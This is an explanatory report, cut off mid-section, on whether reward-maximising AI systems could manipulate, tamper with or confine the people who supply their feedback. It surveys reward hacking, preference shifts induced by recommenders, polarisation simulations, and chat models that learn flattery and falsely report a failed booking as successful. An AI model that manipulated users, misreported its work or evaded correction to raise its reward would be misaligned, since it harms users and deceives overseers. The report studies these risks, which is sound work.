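# Can a reward-maximising AI confine or manipulate the humans who supply its feedback?

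## The scenario, and what counts as manipulating or confining someone

Many AI systems learn from signals that people supply, such as a thumbs-up, a rating or another ten minutes in an app. Developers rely on these signals as a proxy for quality because nobody can specify in code what makes a conversation or a recommendation good. But a system can also get more of the signal by influencing the people who give it. In mild cases, the system flatters them. In extreme cases, which exist only as thought experiments, it takes control of its users so that the good ratings never stop.

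Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describe one such scenario in "You Don't Get What You Train For", the fourth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company trains a chatbot, Mink, to delight its users and keep them paying. Mink becomes far more capable than its makers, and would then prefer its humans drugged or caged to free to log off. As the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares call this the version with no complications and do not expect reality to be so simple.

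Whether a reward-maximising AI could confine or manipulate the people who supply its feedback depends on several separate claims about training, motive and capability. Judging these claims requires fairly exact definitions, because people use "manipulate" for anything from sending a sad emoji to brainwashing.

### Reward, proxy, policy and horizon

The developer of a simpler chatbot than Mink might want it to be useful and good company. The developer can't measure either, so it records how many minutes people spend talking to the chatbot. Those minutes are the *reward*, the number that a training process uses to score behaviour and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They are also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the developer wants. This proxy measures *engagement*, or observable use of a product, such as clicks, messages, minutes and return visits. The chatbot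 scores 4 if it helps someone settle a problem in four minutes, but may score 90 if it spends the evening going round in circles with them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *observed* reward, which the system receives, from the *intended* reward, which would encourage the task itself.

The rule by which the chatbot picks its next reply is its *policy*, in practice a large neural network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that replies which led to more minutes become more frequent. In the textbook version, training looks for the policy with the highest expected total

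R(1) + R(2) + … + R(H),

where R(t) is the reward at step t. H is the *horizon*: how far into the future the rewards reach that the agent takes into account. If H covers a single reply, the chatbot gains only from whatever brings the next message. If H covers a year, it can also gain from habits that take months to form. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a longer horizon opens up more kinds of influence and gives each of them more time to pay off. A short horizon has a fault of its own. Clickbait wins the next click and costs the user's trust only later, after a short-sighted system has stopped counting.

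*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, bases the reward on people's judgement. People compare or rate the chatbot's replies, the developer fits a second model (the reward model) to predict their verdicts, and the chatbot then trains against those predictions. The raters may be paid annotators, but developers also have an interest in training on ordinary users' reactions, which are free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, whereas users reveal information about themselves as they talk. In either case, the *feedback provider* is the person whose ratings, reactions or continued use determine the reward.

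A *reward maximiser* is an agent that chooses actions because it predicts they lead to the most reward, whatever its designers meant by the reward. Training a network on a reward makes behaviour that scored well more frequent, but it does not necessarily produce a reward maximiser, because a network can behave in high-scoring ways without representing the score.

### Gaming and tampering

Suppose training finds a policy that adds twenty minutes a day to the average user's conversations. The chatbot may have become better, since people stay longer with a tutor who explains well, and in that case the proxy has worked as intended. But the log of minutes would look the same if the chatbot had learned to hold back half of each answer, or had made its users lonelier.

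*Feedback gaming* means getting good feedback by exploiting errors in how people judge, without lastingly changing them. Holding back half the answer is one example. Another is an assistant reporting a failed booking as a success, a behaviour that emerged in simulations by Williams and colleagues. The user gives a thumbs-up because he cannot see the failure. *Feedback tampering* means getting good feedback by changing the people or the process that produces it.

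Everitt and colleagues draw the underlying distinction with a toy world, a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area),

where a and b are settings that stand at +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, so a ought to be +1 and b ought to be −1, but at the start they are the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects them. If it steps on certain other squares, it flips them itself. An agent that merely pushes rocks while rocks pay is gaming a faulty rule. One that flips the settings is tampering, and so is one that takes a detour round the user to escape correction. The best plan for an agent that maximises observed reward is to turn both settings to +1 and then collect everything.

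With human feedback, the settings are in a person's head, which makes gaming harder to distinguish from tampering. Everitt and colleagues mention computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to get more "likes", which they would count as tampering if true. In an appendix on terminology, Williams and colleagues reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, for instance to a person's preferences or values, and call the behaviour in their own experiments gaming. They acknowledge that the mathematics would allow either description. Flattery exploits a fixed rule for giving thumbs-up if the user's mood is treated as an input to that rule, but it changes the rule if the mood is treated as part of it.

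Since the formalism does not settle the matter, how long the effect lasts seems the better test. A user who falls for flattery one day can reconsider the next and rate the chatbot lower, but that correction is lost if the user's standards have changed permanently.

A third route does not involve people. If the chatbot gained access to the database of minutes, it could enter 1,440 minutes a day for every account. This is called *wireheading*, which means taking direct control of the reward signal so that it no longer depends on the task. The name goes back to experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button until they forgot to eat.

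### What makes influence manipulative

Terms from both groups can apply to the same act, because gaming and tampering refer to what happens to the feedback, and manipulation, coercion and confinement to what happens to the person.

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The most useful breakdown for AI systems is in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which proposes four elements that a definition might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and raises objections to each.

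An *incentive* exists when a behaviour raises the system's reward in training. This is often the easiest element to establish, at least when the reward is as simple as a count of minutes. But a system may never discover a behaviour that would raise its reward, and a network with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance, without any incentive. Carroll, Chan and colleagues still regard incentives as crucial, because they expect incentives to produce a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

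Requiring *intent* excludes accidents. During training a system tries things at random, and one covert, harmful remark in a million hardly makes it a manipulator. Carroll, Chan and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also report a more concrete test by their co-author Henry Ashton. The system must have had other actions available, be able to observe the result, foresee that its action would bring the result about, and benefit from it. For a chatbot that keeps someone talking, three of these conditions are easy to check. Foresight is harder, because nobody can simply read a language model's expectations off its network. Papers therefore differ on whether to require intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should treat AI manipulation, adopts a definition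 that includes it, while Kenton, Everitt and colleagues leave it out in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021).

The sharpest dispute concerns *covertness*, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change him. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if he assents and coerced if he doesn't. The philosopher Michael Klenk disagrees in *(Online) Manipulation*, and borrows a counterexample. A father tells his grown daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she takes her trip to New York. She sees what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels. Most people would call that manipulation. Nagging and peer pressure also work in the open. Recent usage among AI researchers allows for such cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which presents an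 interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation only as something that "often operates covertly".

Klenk admits that no longer requiring manipulation to be covert creates a problem. If the influence is open and the person goes along willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, and if he goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Klenk proposes that manipulation is *careless* influence, meaning roughly that the manipulator aims at an effect without caring whether it comes about because the other person sees good reasons. This fits the chatbot scored on minutes of use rather well, because its reward depends on whether the user stays, regardless of why.

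*Harm* is the most political of the four. Changing the default on organ donor forms from opt-in to opt-out greatly increases registrations, because people seldom bother to change a default. The change bypasses deliberation, yet many people think it is good. Saying that an influence harmed someone also requires saying how they would have fared without it. For a recommender system, the comparison could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, but that definition would also cover a program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more.

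For systems that learn from feedback, the definition by Kenton and colleagues is the easiest to apply. They call a system's communication manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of three reasons: something bypassed his rational deliberation, he adopted a faulty mental state, or he faced a penalty from the system for not complying. "Benefit" can mean higher reward, which a developer can check. The definition requires an incentive, but not intent, covertness or harm to the person. It is so broad that it covers jokes, plot twists and graphic warnings about smoking, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, but they would rather know about such cases than miss others. That seems right for auditing a chatbot, though a court would need a narrower definition.

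Pressure becomes *coercion* when it leaves a person only one acceptable choice, a definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues take from the philosopher Allen Wood. The person can still reason soundly, and correctly concludes that he had better comply. *Confinement* does not need his compliance, because it removes his ability to stop interacting or to withdraw feedback. A chatbot coerces a user if it threatens to send his private messages to his employer should he close his account. If it instead disables the button for closing the account, it confines him in a small way.

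### Four easier cases

A feed that shows a user only what he likes can be harmless. If he enjoys cycling videos and gets cycling videos, nothing has bypassed his judgement. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a recommender holds coercive power over someone who relies on it, since it can hide options to suit its own objective, but "coercive" seems too strong when the person can open another app. A more serious complication is that the feed can change what he likes. If increasingly extreme clips slowly turn the cyclist into someone who clicks more often and more predictably, the feed has gone from serving him to tampering with him, even though no single recommendation marks the change.

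The second case is a chatbot that answers a goodbye with "don't go yet". The plea is in plain view, so it fails the covertness requirement. It isn't coercion either, since the user can close the window, although the rule that Carroll, Chan and colleagues offer would count it as coercion if he noticed the plea and resented it. Kenton and colleagues' account fits better because it lists guilt-tripping as an example of manipulation, and the guilt is a small penalty for leaving. Some philosophers keep the covertness requirement but apply it to the purpose behind the influence. The user sees the plea but may take it for loneliness, when the chatbot makes it because such pleas lengthened conversations in training. On either account the plea is manipulation. In terms of the feedback, it is gaming unless the pleas have a lasting effect on him.

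Designers use the term "roach motel" for a subscription that takes one click to start and an hour on the telephone to cancel. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "sludge" for the general practice of making an action harder than it need be so that people give up on it. The user still wants to leave and understands the situation, but leaving takes more effort, so this is a weak form of confinement. People have generally built such obstacles by hand, so the intent is easy to trace to the company. If an AI system trained on retention came up with the same obstacles, they would also be feedback tampering, because retention is informative only while people who want to leave can do so. An obstacle to leaving resembles the grid-world agent's detour round the user.

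A care robot that locks the door to keep its patient in conversation is confining him. This is clear without a theory of manipulation, because he knows about the lock, objects to it and cannot leave. If the robot instead withheld his dinner until he agreed to stay, that would be coercion. Calling an act confinement or coercion does not settle whether it is wrong. Care homes lock doors to keep people with dementia from wandering into traffic, and a robot might do so for the same reason. This robot, however, locks the door to raise its score, and the score then stops measuring what it was supposed to, because minutes spent behind a locked door are no evidence that the patient enjoys the company.

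### The user who stays gladly

In the last case, a man talks to his chatbot for an hour a day and thinks that is about right. Over a year, the chatbot persuades him that his friends are tiring and that talking with a machine is better. He now spends six hours a day with it and is content. This is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system that serves him. It is also feedback tampering, because the feedback provider has changed lastingly and the reward has gone up. It is neither coercion nor confinement, since he can leave whenever he likes.

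If the chatbot lied about his friends, it manipulated him. If it argued openly and believably, as a persuasive acquaintance might, then whether something went wrong depends on whether the change was bad for him, and he would answer that differently before and after the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe the same problem with a user called Alice, who asks her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health achieves that more effectively. Alice ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome her earlier self would find horrifying.

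Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalise the problem by letting the reward function depend on the person's state of mind. In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates this at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and from then on he rates each further one at +100. If each step is scored by Bob's rating at the time, the second exposure offsets the first, and over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is to convert him and keep showing him conspiracy theories. The researchers call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best as judged from every state of mind the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because in his natural state he wants the system never to show him such material, but once converted he wants it always to do so.

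The numbers alone don't establish that the natural Bob is the one to heed. If physical exercise replaces conspiracy theories and the −100 and +100 stay the same, the system is like a coach who gets a reluctant man through his first miserable week, and many people would now side with the later self. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may be unable to identify the right standard, so someone has to judge which influences are legitimate.

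Simple rules for choosing which self decides do not remove the need. If the first self always decides, and Bob already believes in conspiracies when training starts, the system must keep feeding him conspiracy theories and should pull him back if he ever drifts away. If the last self always decides, any change is acceptable as long as it is thorough enough. Comparing Bob with how he would have developed if the system had done nothing is useful for detecting influence, but it does not show whether the influence was bad, since people's wishes also get worse on their own.

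Philosophers typically think that *global manipulation*, the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, deprives the victim of free will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few people have explored how it relates to ordinary manipulation, so the literature is of limited help here. The contented user's case lies somewhere between the two, because only some of his wishes have changed and they were changed through conversation.

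The obvious check is to ask him. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users in advance how much time they want to spend on it next month, then ask after a change whether they approve. Here the answers conflict, because he wanted to spend an hour a day beforehand but fully approves afterwards. A developer who kept the first answer would at least notice the conflict, but one who collects only current ratings would miss it because the man now gives the chatbot top marks. Those marks go into its next round of training.

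## How an engagement measure comes apart from what people value

The man who spends six hours a day with his chatbot misleads its developer because he has changed, but a developer who counts minutes can be misled even when users stay the same. A feed that only chooses among existing videos can increase the time people spend on it while giving them less of what they value, even if their tastes never change. Good evidence from a real platform supports this static gap between time spent and what people value. A second, dynamic gap opens when the system can also increase the time spent by changing its users, and most of the evidence for that gap comes from simulations.

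### Choosing among contents

Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to appear more selective. In trained systems, the proxy measure and the true value sometimes rise together at first, and then the true value collapses while the proxy keeps rising. In experiments by Pan and colleagues that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimising hand-made proxies led to this kind of failure in five of nine settings.

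Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a proxy is safe to optimise. They call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′),

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. If no such pair exists, a step up on the proxy can never be a step down in true value.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to its owner. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable, because a higher-scoring choice of rooms never leaves fewer rooms clean. A proxy that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic (one point, one clean room) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (no points, two clean rooms).

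Even the two-room proxy is safe only if the robot cleans each room either always or never. If the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room, the proxy can score a worse policy higher. Cleaning the attic half the time earns half a point and produces half a clean room on average, while cleaning the kitchen every time earns no points but produces one clean room.

The same problem arises beyond cleaning robots. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over situations and actions, of each reward multiplied by how often the policy brings it about, so it is linear in those frequencies. A system that can freely adjust the probabilities of its actions can move the frequencies a little in any direction. If two linear functions don't point the same way, some small change raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any set of policies with room for such small adjustments,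 a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same expected reward. The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current ones. The result still holds when the set is limited to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

When the set of policies is finite and their frequencies do not all lie on one straight line, there is always a non-constant proxy that differs from the true reward but cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the straight-line condition as a correction to the original theorem. If the frequencies do all lie on one line, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal.

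The first theorem applies to a feed that shows each kind of video with an adjustable probability. So unless ranking every possible feed by minutes watched gives exactly the same order as its users' own ranking, some adjustment increases the minutes and makes the feed worse for them. The theorem requires only weak assumptions, but it establishes only that such an adjustment exists. Training may never find it, or the feed may become only trivially worse. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

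Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a test closer to what a company would want to know. It applies to a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the feed the company already runs. The proxy fails if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as the less strict of the two.

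How much can go wrong depends on what the proxy leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a feed whose designer cares about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designer wants to maximise their sum, but attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality because they are the easiest to measure.

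Suppose the feed starts with 3 each for revenue and quality and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. Optimising the proxy raises the total at first. If the system shifts resources evenly, the total peaks at 20, when all four are at 5. But the proxy keeps rising after that. If nothing can fall below zero, the proxy reaches its maximum when revenue and quality are at about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are at zero. The total is then only 14.1.

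The damage stops there only because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can keep getting worse. It requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction ends in a state that is impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns. It also requires that at least one of the neglected attributes can fall low enough. Under these conditions, maximising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes the person worse off by any given amount.

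The theorem depends heavily on scarcity. It assumes that all the attributes draw on the same limited resources, so a system can always raise the proxy by taking resources from attributes the proxy omits. If well-being rose with engagement, omitting it from the proxy would do little harm. The theorem also describes optimisation carried to its limit, and a company would probably change its feed long before that.

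Adding what users value to the reward can fail to fix it if the reward still counts time spent. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a reward can be correct except for a small bonus for an intermediate step and still produce severe misalignment. A dating app has roughly this structure, because people browse to find a partner and those who find one leave for a long time. Suppose the app earns 100 points for a match, which is what its users want, and 5 points for each day a user browses. If a match keeps someone away for a year, matching them at once earns about 0.3 points a day, while letting them browse forever earns 5. An app that maximised its daily average would therefore never make the match.

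### What Twitter's users said they wanted

These results show that the gap can exist. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured it on Twitter, now X. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

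The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the page while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. This chronological list was the baseline, since it reflects the user's own choice of whom to follow. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

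Users rated the tweets chosen by the algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own randomised experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. The feed that keeps people on the platform longer therefore shows them political tweets that they say they want less than the ones in the chronological feed.

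The tweets' content helps explain why. The political tweets that the algorithm selected expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and they were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations each). Users felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had registered these hypotheses in advance, and labelling the tweets' content with the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. They had also registered the hypothesis that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that pleasant feelings bring people back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

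Twitter's feed passes Laidlaw and colleagues' test as a whole but fails it on politics, if the chronological list is the reference and users' own answers are the true reward. The test applies only loosely, because the ranking algorithm surely fell short of the most engaging feed possible, but the case still fits the mathematics fairly well. Engagement is generally a decent guide to what people want, but a poor one in areas where anger holds attention.

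Users' answers are also a proxy for what they value. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each user by these answers and kept the top ten. The selected tweets were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because the ranking removed tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same, so users wanted less abuse of their own side but did not mind abuse of the other. The ranking had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so the results may understate what a platform could do with all its tweets.

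The sample also differed from Twitter users at large. In the audit, 53 per cent were aged 18 to 34 and 56 per cent were Democrats, against 33 and 43 per cent of the Twitter users in a national election survey. Participants also answered questions about every tweet, which is not much like scrolling. More importantly for this report, the audit recorded each feed at one point in time, so it can show that an algorithm selects tweets badly but not that it changes the people who use it.

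### Gaining by changing the user

Suppose a feed has two kinds of content. Content A keeps a casual user on the feed for 10 minutes a day. Content B keeps him there for 8, but after three days of B he is dependent and stays for 20 minutes a day from then on. Whenever he is asked, he rates the days with A as good and the days with B as bad.

| Days counted | Minutes from A | Minutes from B |
|---|---|---|
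| 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 30 | 24 |
| 4 | 40 | 44 |
| 10 | 100 | 164 |

A system that maximises one day's minutes picks A. Over H days, where H is at least 3, A yields 10H minutes and B yields 20H − 36. B yields more when H exceeds 3.6, so a system that maximises total minutes over four or more days does best by showing B from the start.

Many training methods multiply a reward by a discount factor γ for each day of delay, instead of using a sharp cut-off. Tomorrow's reward then counts for γ times as much as today's, the next day's for γ², and so on. B earns more total reward if 8 + 12γ³ is greater than 10, which holds for any γ above about 0.55, so a system could count tomorrow's minutes at only 60 per cent of today's and still make the man dependent.

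Unlike the user who came to love his chatbot, this man never approves of what the system does to him. The case therefore avoids the question of which self should decide, yet minutes are still a poor measure of what he values. During the first three days, the ranking by minutes agrees with his own, so a short trial might persuade a developer that minutes were a good proxy. The system has to discover the effect, though. If it chose at random each day, it would have a one in eight chance of showing B on three given days in a row, and it would lose six minutes over those days before gaining anything.

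Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version for a user with two possible states of mind, a world without chance events, and an influence that the system can exert but not undo. Suppose the highest long-run average reward the system can earn is greater after the influence than without it. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the reward, as the user judges it at each moment, exerts the influence. In the example, the long-run averages are 20 minutes with the influence and 10 without. Any reward the system gives up to bring about the change affects only how long the horizon has to be, since a finite loss becomes negligible in a long enough average.

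They also argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning already use this kind of objective, because their reward comes from clicks, and each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Scoring everything by the user's original wishes can also produce a gap between the reward and what he values. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that maximises his original wishes persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he later scores that life at −10 per step.

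Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the best-known claim about how feeds would change people, which is that an algorithm that maximises clicks gains by making its users more predictable. If a user wants politics on half of his visits and cooking on the other half, with nothing to indicate which, a feed with room for one item gets a click half the time, however good its model of him. If he comes to want only politics, the feed gets a click every time, so clicks double even though the recommendations are no better than before. Russell's argument requires only that the algorithm has a long enough horizon and that the user's tastes respond to what he sees. The algorithm doesn't need to have any view about politics, or even to represent the user as a person.

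### What simulated recommenders learned

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates this mechanism. Each simulated user has a taste, represented as an angle, and all users start with similar tastes. Users pick items from a list, and their tastes then drift towards tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more reward from them.

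The researchers compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. The long-horizon system earned 7.49 in total engagement, against 5.71 for the myopic one, by driving users away from their original tastes and towards similar ones. Its recommendations scored −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes, while the myopic system's scored 1.99. Original tastes are a crude standard because people also change for good reasons, so the researchers also judged the recommendations by the tastes users would have developed if recommendations had been random. The long-horizon system scored −1.09 on this measure and the myopic system scored 2.01. The myopic system shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less.

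These numbers illustrate Russell's claim well, but they are weak evidence for it, because the simulation assumes the main point in dispute, that predictable users are more profitable. The researchers say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. The experiment does show that an ordinary training method finds and uses such an incentive without being told to.

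Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, looked at polarisation. Their recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user has three click probabilities, one for each source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts at 0.4 for left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the others. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on field research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

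The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to, on five users ranging from strong left to strong right. It learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the side the user disliked, although he seldom clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed articles from his own side, which he now clicked on more often than he would have at the start. It could not polarise the centrist, and showed him centrist articles instead. The strategy carried over to users who had not appeared in training.

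A simple policy that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much reward as the manipulative one. Although this simple policy did little manipulation, repeated training runs kept arriving at the manipulative policy instead. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat this as a reason for more concern, since the system took the harmful route when a harmless one would have earned almost as much. The result can also be read as good news for designers, because giving up manipulation should reduce the reward only slightly.

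Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a test for whether a recommender exploits its influence. They compare its policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on anyone's preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence. The test does not require intent, and a system passes if it changes people only as a side effect of serving them. Nobody can run the test on a live platform, because there is no world without those effects to compare it with.

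In both simulations, the obvious precaution is a short horizon, which keeps the system on A in the two-content example. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether a system with a nominally short horizon ignores the future in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. For a feed, this includes changes in who uses it as well as in what users want. A news feed full of inflammatory stories may drive moderates away, leaving users who are easier to predict, even if nobody's opinions have changed.

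Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem to a game with two moves. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −½. A learner that counts only the current round should still defect, for the same reason that a one-day maximiser should pick A.

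Ordinary short-horizon learners did defect. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent copying, although each one still counted only the current round's reward. Learners that happened to cooperate had better scores by the time of copying, so the copying selected for behaviour that improved later rounds.

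Q-learning failed even without an outer procedure. With its horizon set to a single round, it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five. The learner seldom switched between cooperating and defecting, and it could not observe its own previous move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included the benefit of having cooperated in the round before.

These failures matter because companies also select among algorithms. Milli and colleagues mention that platforms run randomised tests to find the ranking algorithm that retains users best. Suppose a company tests several one-day maximisers, one of which shows B because of a fault, and after ten days keeps the version with the most minutes. It will keep the faulty one, because the length of the test has introduced a ten-day horizon that no engineer chose. This is an extrapolation, since Krueger and colleagues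 did not study company tests, but the selection works in much the same way.

The researchers built a toy news recommender in which articles change users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training made its predictions accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The researchers had built these changes into the environment, so the finding is only that the training method amplified them. It amplified them only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and weaker recommenders with population-based training caused less change than ordinary ones. If this holds more generally, a trial with a weak system could give false reassurance about a stronger one.

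Small influences might also add up. In simulations by Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023, *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*), an AI system drastically changes people's goals, although its influence on their values is ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. As in the other studies, the people are simulated, and how much their goals change depends on the rules the researchers wrote for them.

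### Evidence from real users

Field research supports the individual links in the argument better than the argument as a whole. The Twitter users' feelings about their opponents indicate that people do respond to what feeds show them, at least in the short run. Companies have also moved towards longer horizons, and Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook among the platforms that have begun to use reinforcement learning. Longer horizons let a system gain reward by influencing users slowly, but YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait, according to Carroll, Foote and colleagues.

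The evidence for lasting change is much weaker. Milli and colleagues discuss experiments by Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on people's hostility towards the other political side. The experiments measured this between two weeks and three months after they began. Later studies have also cast doubt on the popular idea that YouTube's recommendations lead people step by step to extremist videos. They found that viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material.

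This should lower confidence in the stronger versions of Russell's claim, particularly the idea that feeds have already remade their users' politics, but it does not refute the mechanism. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted replies and retweets is optimised for the short term and gets little reward for changing users, so a null result for it is weak evidence about a system trained on months of use. The experiments also altered only some users' feeds and left the rest of the platform the same. They therefore could not measure the effects of writers learning which posts the algorithm rewards and producing more of them, or of people following accounts because the feed keeps showing them. Feeds might also change things other than hostility towards political opponents. The man in the two-content example, for instance, could become dependent while his political opinions stayed the same.

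His case should be easier to detect than a change in political views, because he spends more time while his ratings stay low. But a platform would have to ask for the ratings. Milli and colleagues note that real platforms rarely observe the preferences users state through surveys or "do not recommend" buttons, and still rank mostly by engagement.

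## What chat models learn when users' approval is the reward

A feed chooses among items that people have already made, whereas a chat model writes each reply itself. Training it on users' approval can therefore change its tone, its advice and what it presents as true. The best-known result is *sycophancy*, telling users what they like to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. Earlier studies found that language models tend to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. Williams and colleagues note that it was unclear how much of this came from training on human feedback and how much from the models' initial training on text.

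A chat model may flatter a user because it predicts that praise will please him, or because praise scored well in training and so became more frequent, without the model predicting anything about him. Neither explanation requires reward itself to be the model's goal. The difference between them matters for more capable systems, because a model that plans its influence could find new methods in situations that training never covered, while a model that repeats what worked before would probably fail there.

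### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams and colleagues trained a chat model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users because repeatedly deploying the chat model to real people would have been expensive and, with topics such as addiction, ethically doubtful. The chat model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already gone through safety training.

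The researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations of four kinds. In the therapy setting, the user describes a problem such as gambling or violent anger and wants encouragement to carry on. In the advice setting, they wonder whether to try something risky for the first time. In the booking setting, they ask for a ticket but don't see that the booking tool fails. In the politics setting, they ask a question that reveals their views.

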